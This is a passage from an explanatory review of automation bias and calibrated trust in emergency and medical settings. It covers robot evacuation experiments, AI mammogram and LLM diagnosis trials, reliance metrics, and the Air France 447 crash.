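Finally, people may check less carefully if they feel that the tool shares responsibility for the decision. The registration record of a trial described below, which MedPath reproduces, lists this explanation alongside saved effort and overconfidence in technology. The explanations are hard to separate because most experiments record only the final answer. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have trusted the software, wanted to save time, or both.

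### The evacuation robot

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers staged a fire to see whether people would follow a robot that had just made mistakes. The 42 volunteers, most of them students, did not know the experiment's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

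While the volunteers were behind a closed door in the conference room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had used to enter the building.

In the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly only minutes earlier. Another 16 volunteers took part in several smaller variants. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and a member of the team apologised that it was "broken again". Some people still followed it during the fire. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way and no visible exit. Some people followed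 even this instruction, and most did not leave by the safe route they knew.

Two of the experimenters later wrote in Communications of the ACM that 95% of participants either followed the robot or stood beside it. Those who stood beside it were not obeying it, but staying put would not have helped them escape a real fire. Most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would program it to lead people astray. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In their earlier computer simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes.

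Even with the small sample, the estimated rate of following is high. All 26 people followed the robot, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 100% for the true rate. For the 13 who had seen the robot perform badly, the interval is about 75% to 100%. The small numbers matter more for the variants, and none of these intervals measures how people other than American students would behave.

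The volunteers may have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot, which is harder to rule out. They were in a university building and had agreed to take part in a study, so they may have assumed that nobody would put them in real danger, or that following the robot was part of the task.

Following the robot in the main experiment was not clearly a mistake, because the robot pointed to a real exit, away from a corridor full of smoke. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people fleeing a building sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit in favour of the entrance they know, and a good guide robot would correct that. The dark room variant is stronger evidence of overreliance because the robot's advice was plainly bad, but few people took part in it.

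People in an experiment by Booth and colleagues did not know they were being studied, so trust in the experimenters could not have influenced them. A robot waited at the locked door of a dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen people suspected that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. The experiment shows that people may comply with a robot even after they have thought of a serious danger, although it did not test behavior in an emergency.

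Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality test to answer the objection more directly. A robot leads participants around a university building, encourages them to explore, and tells them they may use any exit. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then advises hiding even though there are exits nearby, and finally tries to lead participants towards a distant exit close to the gunman. For a comparison group, the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, to show what people do without its advice.

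Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the simulated attack seriously and behave much as people did in the earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures. They also cite a 2020 follow-up with a staged emergency as further evidence that people follow a robot away from marked exits, particularly if it looks human. Alan Wagner, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, worked on both follow-ups, so a replication by an unconnected team would strengthen the evidence considerably.

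### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Wrong advice can mislead radiologists too, although they have far more relevant training than students in a smoky corridor. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

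RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group, and Sánchez reports the full results.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

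Experience helped, but even the best group, radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members.

The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist working alone would rate 60% of the mammograms correctly. Right suggestions would then have raised accuracy by 20 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40.

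The researchers simulated the AI system and chose its ratings, which let them decide exactly when its advice would be wrong. With a real tool that erred in 2% of cases, each radiologist would have had to read about 600 mammograms to encounter 12 errors. A simulated tool can therefore show, with fewer cases, that people are susceptible to bad advice and who is most susceptible.

The study cannot show how often patients would be harmed. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of tools in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. A real tool's mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones the researchers invented. A more accurate tool would mislead radiologists less often, but they might be less alert to each mistake because they would have had less reason to doubt the tool.

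Omissions by an AI have a similar effect. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so this result too measures susceptibility to those errors rather than everyday harm.

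AI has helped in actual screening. A Swedish trial randomised more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. The AI presumably misled some radiologists in this trial too, but it helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

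### Doctors and wrong advice from language models

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. From June to August 2025, it enrolled 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

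*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over six cases, and the flawed advice contained errors in only three of them. If the advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, it lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points.

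The course did not make the physicians immune to flawed advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained group to test this, and no group without AI to test whether flawed advice was worse than none. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger than the average across all participants.

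A later trial used the same design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw each recommendation with a rating of its likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The ratings evidently helped physicians resist more of the bad advice by giving them a reason to doubt it.

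Advice from a language model has usually helped or made little difference when no errors were inserted. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for emergencies. Fifty American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Initially, 12% chose the correct option of giving aspirin and sending the patient to an emergency department, while 26% would have sent the patient home for a week. Physicians could change their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice, and their average score over four questions rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other.

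The two groups saw different actors, but both received the AI advice, so part of the gain could have come from thinking about the questions again. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written description of a heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot the subtle changes themselves. The researchers add that by May 2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave a worse answer to the same case, recommending a stress test within two or three days. Physicians willing to follow good advice might well have followed this worse advice too.

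Other trials have had mixed results. In a 2024 trial of difficult written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Ignoring correct advice was probably a larger problem than automation bias, as it was for the Copenhagen dispatchers. Automation bias cannot explain the result, since copying the model would have raised the physicians' scores. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that AI advice improved physicians' diagnoses in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, whether the advice came before or after the physicians' own opinion.

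These results are compatible with the trials of wrong advice, because the overall effect of a tool depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how people respond:

Change in accuracy = (A × r) − (B × d)

Here A is the share of cases in which the person alone would be wrong and the tool is right, and B is the share in which the person alone would be right and the tool is wrong. The person adopts the tool's answer in a fraction r of the first group and a fraction d of the second. In the study of 46 physicians described above, r was 64.3% and d was 35.4%, and the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

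Suppose that a doctor with those habits is right 80% of the time alone, and that the doctor's mistakes and the tool's are unrelated. A tool that is right 90% of the time would raise the doctor's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, while one that is right half the time would lower it by about 8. To break even, the tool would have to be right about 69% of the time. A tool can be well above that level on ordinary cases but below it on emergencies, as ChatGPT Health was in the triage test, so it could help the same doctor on most days but lead to more mistakes in emergencies.

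Patients are easier to mislead than doctors. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 tested an AI skin-diagnosis tool on nearly 800 people. When the tool explained its reasoning in plain language, correct advice improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13%, and wrong advice reduced it by about 21%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Unlike the physicians in Pakistan, experienced primary care physicians did not become less accurate when the AI was wrong. But the tasks were very different, and a doctor can check a suggestion about a skin condition against the picture. Even these physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

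### What time pressure does

Hou and colleagues link a hurried first look at a case to more reliance on AI. They also conclude from earlier experiments that people rely on AI less when they have time to think after receiving its advice. The results of those experiments are more mixed, and one found that time after the advice increased reliance.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how much time people had before and after seeing an AI suggestion. Participants worked on spatial puzzles or estimated quantities, and gave a first answer before seeing the suggestion. Those with more time after the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of more time beforehand depended on the task.

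Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked members of the public to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without a countdown, and the countdown did not significantly increase how often they accepted poor advice. However, people who had worked with the countdown kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 people to work either with or without time pressure throughout. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, time pressure increased how often they accepted poor advice.

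One explanation that fits both sets of results is anchoring, the tendency to stay with the first answer one encounters. People in a hurry have too little time to move away from the AI's answer if it comes first, or to be persuaded by it if they have already given their own. Anchoring would also help to explain the Copenhagen results, where the alert appeared during a call on which the dispatcher had already begun to form a view. No experiment in an emergency service has yet tested this explanation by giving the AI's advice both before and after people answer for themselves.

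Relying more on automated advice can help when the advice is right. The problem is *overreliance*, or following advice that is wrong, and time pressure seems to increase it. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), a time limit made people in an online task worse at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. The risk of losing money instead made people spend 40% longer on their first decision. An emergency combines high stakes with little time, so neither result alone predicts what a paramedic would do.

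*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that time pressure did not make pathology experts abandon correct answers for wrong AI advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts' overall reliance on the AI's estimates also rose modestly under time pressure, from an average of 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

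Almost none of this research took place in real emergencies. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and a countdown on a screen creates less pressure than a patient who has stopped breathing. The ambulance clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed were mostly imagining tools they had never used. Trials with real patients also tend to take place in calmer settings. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, for example, doctors' notes showed no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments, but these patients were on their way to a specialist's appointment.

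Two trials measured how staff used automated alerts in real emergencies. The Copenhagen dispatchers barely changed what they did. The other trial, which Sánchez reviews, included 243 treated patients at four American stroke centres. Software that detected blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team by group message shortened the time to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. Neither trial measured how often staff followed an alert against their own correct judgement. Researchers cannot ethically give wrong advice in a real patient's emergency care, so the rate of automation bias in those conditions remains unknown.

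## What calibrated trust requires and how it is measured

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a tool's reliability in the case at hand. It is a better aim than less trust overall, because people told to trust automated advice less would avoid some wrong suggestions but also reject more correct ones. Rejecting correct suggestions was probably the larger problem in the 2024 GPT-4 trial.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

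Much of the research on calibrated trust builds on Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the advice or leaving an autopilot on.

How much people trust a tool can differ from how much they rely on it. A paramedic may trust a tool but have no time to open it, or doubt it and follow it anyway because she doubts her own judgement more. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own first answer, and 35.9% of the time when they had the most. Asking people how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for observing what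 they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that it changes substantially when capability does. If a chatbot's advice is far worse for a severe asthma attack than for a rash, someone who trusts it only slightly less about the asthma attack has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to the function and the moment. For example, a call-taker using the Basque centre's transcription tool would rely on it for a number plate but not for the rest of a hands-free call.

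When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The crew's trust may have matched the system's long-term record, but not its condition that day.

Hiring sceptical people might not solve the problem. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust when a system's performance changes.

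### The tool's confidence and the user's trust

Many tools attach a probability to each answer. That probability is calibrated if, for example, the tool is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90%. The user's trust is a separate quantity, because a user can believe the displayed number, discount it or ignore it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, describe the relationship with an equation:

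log[v ÷ (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here c is the confidence the tool displays, and v is the user's estimate of the chance that the tool is right. The user's baseline trust is b, and w measures how strongly the user responds to changes in the displayed confidence. For someone with b = 0 and w = 1, v equals c. The 200 people in Li and Steyvers' experiment started with an average b of about 0.6, so they treated a displayed confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right.

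A user can have calibrated trust in an overconfident tool by correcting for its overconfidence. A user who believes every number a tool gives has calibrated trust only if those numbers are accurate for the kind of case at hand.

### When to rely on a tool

If all errors are equally harmful, a person should rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right in that kind of case. If they are not, the comparison has to include the harm:

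Rely on the tool when (tool's error rate × average harm of its errors) < (person's error rate × average harm of the person's errors)

In this invented example, a tool is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of emergencies. A person is right in 80% of both, and 50 of every 1,000 cases are emergencies.

| Policy | Errors in 950 ordinary cases | Errors in 50 emergencies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
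| Never follow the tool | 190 | 10 | 80% |
| Always follow the tool | 95 | 25 | 88% |
| Follow the tool only in ordinary cases | 95 | 10 | 89.5% |

Always following the tool improves overall accuracy, because it prevents 95 ordinary errors and adds 15 errors in emergencies. But it does more harm than never following the tool if an emergency error is more than about 6.3 times as harmful as an ordinary one (95 ÷ 15). A missed heart attack is probably much more than 6.3 times as harmful as a needless appointment.

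The tool's stated confidence might give no warning of this. If the tool displayed 88% for every answer, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 cases, but the tool would be wrong in half the emergencies.

Following the tool only in ordinary cases is the best of these policies, but the person has to recognise an emergency before deciding whether to trust the tool. If the person recognised only 30 of the 50 emergencies and followed the tool in the other 20, the expected number of errors across the 50 would be 16 instead of 10. People can apply this policy more easily when the tool's weakness has a visible sign, such as a hands-free call or a patient whose condition is getting worse.

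### Why users cannot learn this from experience

Suppose a user has seen the tool handle 20 emergencies without a failure. The highest failure rate f that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 14%

A tool that fails in 14% of emergencies would still handle 20 in a row without failing about one time in 20. If 5% of cases are emergencies, a user would need about 400 cases to see 20 emergencies. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take 299 emergencies without a failure, or about 6,000 cases.

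Whether 20 successes are enough depends on the alternative. They would justify choosing the tool over the person in the example, who is wrong in 20% of emergencies, but not over an expert who is wrong in 5%.

A short record can also make a good tool look bad. One failure in three emergencies is compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 91%. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) notes that people sometimes reject an accurate system after seeing one failure.

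A tool that failed in half of all emergencies would be much easier to detect, since it would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in five emergencies. But users would notice a failure only if they found out that the answer was wrong, and call-takers may never learn what happened to a patient.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback on the correct answers affects people's reliance on an AI assistant. People answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and with a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for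 the accurate one. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. An experienced dispatcher would probably recognise some bad advice without being told. But professionals are least able to judge an answer in the cases where they most need help.

A developer's choice of training data can also make it harder for people to learn when to rely on a tool. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people use a screening tool to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. One version was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. People's reliance became more appropriate over time with the balanced version, but the other version disrupted this improvement. This small study suggests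 that adding extra examples of a rare emergency to make up for a shortage in the training data could make a tool's advice harder to judge if the tool then reports that emergency too often.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two widely used measures in 2023. Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

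Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the tool was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the tool was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the tool was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the tool was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 1 for someone who always told good advice from bad. Someone who always followed the tool would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never followed it would have the reverse. Forty-six physicians who answered medical questions with a language model had a RAIR of 0.643 and an RSR of 0.646.

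In the example above, if the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, a person with the physicians' RAIR and RSR would make about 107 errors in ordinary cases instead of 190, but about 14 in emergencies instead of 10. Average RAIR and RSR can therefore look acceptable even when the tool makes emergency decisions worse, so researchers need to report both measures separately for emergencies.

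*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests that researchers use for excessive reliance. Under the strictest, people rely too much if they give up correct answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for correct advice. The physicians did not, so their habits would not count as excessive reliance under that test.

A simpler test on the list counts reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than it is right. The tool is right 90% of the time in ordinary cases, so by this test someone who always followed it in those cases would rely on it too much. But a person who cannot tell which 10% of the advice is wrong does best by following it every time, as with the alarms in the probability-matching experiment.

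RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where the person and the tool gave the same first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person would have relied on the tool. Asking for a first answer also changes the situation, since many emergency tools offer advice before the user has formed a view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step procedure, 20 tested novices, and seven simulated the AI. The measures are sound, but researchers have rarely applied them to professionals doing their own work.

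### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

People using an AI tool often do worse than the tool alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this contradiction by separating how often people follow a tool from how well they choose when to follow it.

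They first define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the tool. They then compare the person's actual score, B, with two ideals. R is the best expected score for someone choosing between the two answers with all the available information. Rₘ is the best score for someone who chooses equally well but has to follow the tool as often as the real person did. Dividing by Δ, the gain of R over always using whichever of the two is better on average, puts the losses on a common scale:

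Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ Δ

In the invented example, if each question has two possible answers and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the two disagree in 272 of the 1,000 cases, of which 247 are ordinary and 25 are emergencies. If the only useful information is whether a case is an emergency, the ideal user follows the tool in the 247 ordinary cases and keeps their own answer in the 25 emergencies. This user gets 895 of the 1,000 cases right, 15 more than by always following the tool.

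Suppose someone also follows the tool in 247 disagreements but picks them at random. This person gets about 873 cases right and makes about 24 errors in emergencies instead of 10. The reliance loss is zero because the person follows the tool as often as the ideal user does. The discrimination loss is about 1.5 (22 ÷ 15), so choosing the disagreements poorly loses more than the whole benefit of combining person and tool. Trusting the tool more in every case would reduce ordinary errors but slightly increase errors in emergencies, and trusting it less would do the opposite.

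Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI. The participants did follow the AI too often, as the original researchers had thought, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review did, while the reliance loss was similar.

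Given these results, a remedy has to do more than lower the level of reliance, which a general warning that AI can make mistakes might do. It has to help dispatchers decide which alerts to doubt, for example by telling them that the tool often underestimates slowly worsening asthma.

### How well the remedies work

Displaying uncertainty can help if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as the accuracy ratings did in the trial of nudges for physicians. Vague caution helps less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also cites evidence that a tool's observed accuracy affects whether people accept its answers more than its stated confidence does. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people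 switched to the AI's answer.

Even a clear display of a model's confidence fails if the model is confidently wrong, as the psychiatric chatbots were whenever they under-triaged an emergency. Showing their confidence would only have made the wrong advice more persuasive.

Explanations also have a disappointing record. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations of the AI's advice. This is probably because explanations often make all advice more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed advice was no different for wrong advice than for right advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations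 and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Following advice more often improves average results when the tool is usually right, but it would do harm in emergencies where the tool is usually wrong.

This trade-off is clearer with explanations that use similar examples. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples than with explanations based on a case's features, but RSR with examples was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. Both ranges are wide, so the true effects could be small or large.

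*AI, Take the Wheel* reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. They probably worked because people could check them. A patient or nurse could verify a chatbot's statement that the four doses from the inhaler had failed, but not a general account of how the model weighs symptoms. Citations also need checking because they can increase trust even when the source only weakly supports the claim, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes.

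Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is the best-supported way to reduce overreliance. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list them among the few that improved reliance, whereas showing the AI's uncertainty and two common kinds of explanation had no effect. But these measures also lead people to reject more correct advice, as Lu and colleagues point out, and to spend more time and effort. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, similarly found that when a language model left its answer implicit, people kept more of their own correct answers on both tasks but needed significantly more time.

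An extra minute may be acceptable when a nurse is sorting patients in a waiting room, but not when a dispatcher is listening for a cardiac arrest. A service could limit the delay by showing warnings of danger at once and withholding only reassuring advice until the person has recorded a judgement. The delay would then apply only to the advice that is most dangerous when wrong, though nobody appears to have tested this arrangement in an emergency service.

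Practice with the tool's errors has produced some of the largest improvements, though in a very artificial task. In an experiment that took about nine minutes, Li and Steyvers asked people to judge whether an AI was right from its displayed confidence alone, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten.

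The AI in that experiment was wrong half the time, so people saw about 25 errors in 50 cases, far more than a good tool would make in ordinary work. Training therefore has to include far more of the tool's known failures than daily work does, which an emergency service could arrange by replaying past calls. Staff would also need to know that the exercise exaggerates the error rate. In one study in Raees and Papangelis' review, people asked to look for an AI system's faults formed a poor impression of it, which made their reliance on it less appropriate.

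Practice also works badly when the signal is misleading. When Li and Steyvers reversed the AI's confidence, so that it was more often right when it reported low confidence, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. A fault with no consistent pattern, such as ChatGPT Health's erratic crisis banners, would be even harder to learn, so the developer has to fix it.

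### Whether calibrating trust is the right aim

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it does not fit. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. A tool correctly identifies the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter. The hiker takes it, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. A standard study would count this as appropriate reliance because the advice was accurate and the hiker followed it.

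Benk and Sokol explain this using a distinction from decision theory. In a "small world", the options, possible outcomes and goals are clear, even if the probabilities are not. In a "large world", some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown or change during the decision. Calibration requires a correct answer to judge the tool against, and a large-world decision may not have one. Calibration also reduces the decision to accepting or rejecting advice, when the hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol want tools to also help people work out their goals, options and uncertainties.

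Critics of calibration accept that it is useful for well-defined problems, and many emergency tools address problems of that kind. Doctors can later establish whether a caller's heart had stopped or whether a patient needed hospital treatment. For these tasks, defenders of calibration can reply that abandoning it would remove the clearest way to find out whether people are following dangerous advice.

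Defenders can also answer the hiking example with Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. The hiker should have trusted the tool about the length of the path but not about its safety. On this view, the hiker's trust was badly calibrated, and the study that counted it as appropriate assessed trust too narrowly. Guo and colleagues' method can include a head injury as a harm if someone has identified the risk and can estimate its probability.

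Benk and Sokol's criticism is strongest under that condition. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town before a flood may not know which roads will stay open, how many people will refuse to leave or what the next forecast will show. Calibrated trust in the flood forecast would still help, but the official would also have to weigh these unknowns in deciding when to order the evacuation. Measures that record only whether people accept or reject advice would also leave out the value of a third response, such as a dispatcher questioning the caller again after a doubtful cardiac arrest alert.

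## Loss of skill and sudden handover to people

A dispatcher can question a doubtful cardiac arrest alert only if she still knows how to recognise an arrest without the software. Automation can weaken that ability by removing the practice that maintains it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before emergency services used AI.

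### What automation leaves people to do

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

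Taking over from an automated system is difficult because operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has only watched a screen for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. The system also tends to hand over control when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

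Knowledge fades in a similar way, and classroom teaching without practice does little to replace it. Many of the people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that the plants were relying on skills that later operators would never have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

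### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, one flying and the other monitoring.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
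|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the speed sensors, and the pilot flying takes the controls |
| 2:10:16 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds"; the pilot flying is raising the nose |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning begins; the pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
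| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns; the warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous warning, and they never recognised the stall.

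The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. The same fault also removed the automatic protection that normally prevents an A330 from stalling, so the pilots took over an aircraft that was easier to stall than usual.

The stall warning then became misleading. Its software rejected readings of the wings' angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. Raising the nose could silence the warning, and lowering it could make the readings valid and set off the warning again. At least twice, when it was probably already too late to recover, the pilot flying appears to have responded to the renewed warning by raising the nose.

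The displays did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but displayed no message about it, so the pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. No instrument showed the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back several times, at one point indicating that the pilot should raise the nose.

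Air France had not trained either co-pilot to fly by hand or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, when they knew the warning was coming. Ordinary work also gave them little practice at the controls. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings.

The crew also made serious errors. The pilot flying raised the nose sharply, and neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-speed procedure. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend, but never gave him a definite target.

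The BEA found that other crews who had lost their speed readings had also failed to apply the procedure or had dismissed stall warnings as false. Those flights stayed close to their intended paths, however, so the large nose-up inputs on Air France 447 still mattered.

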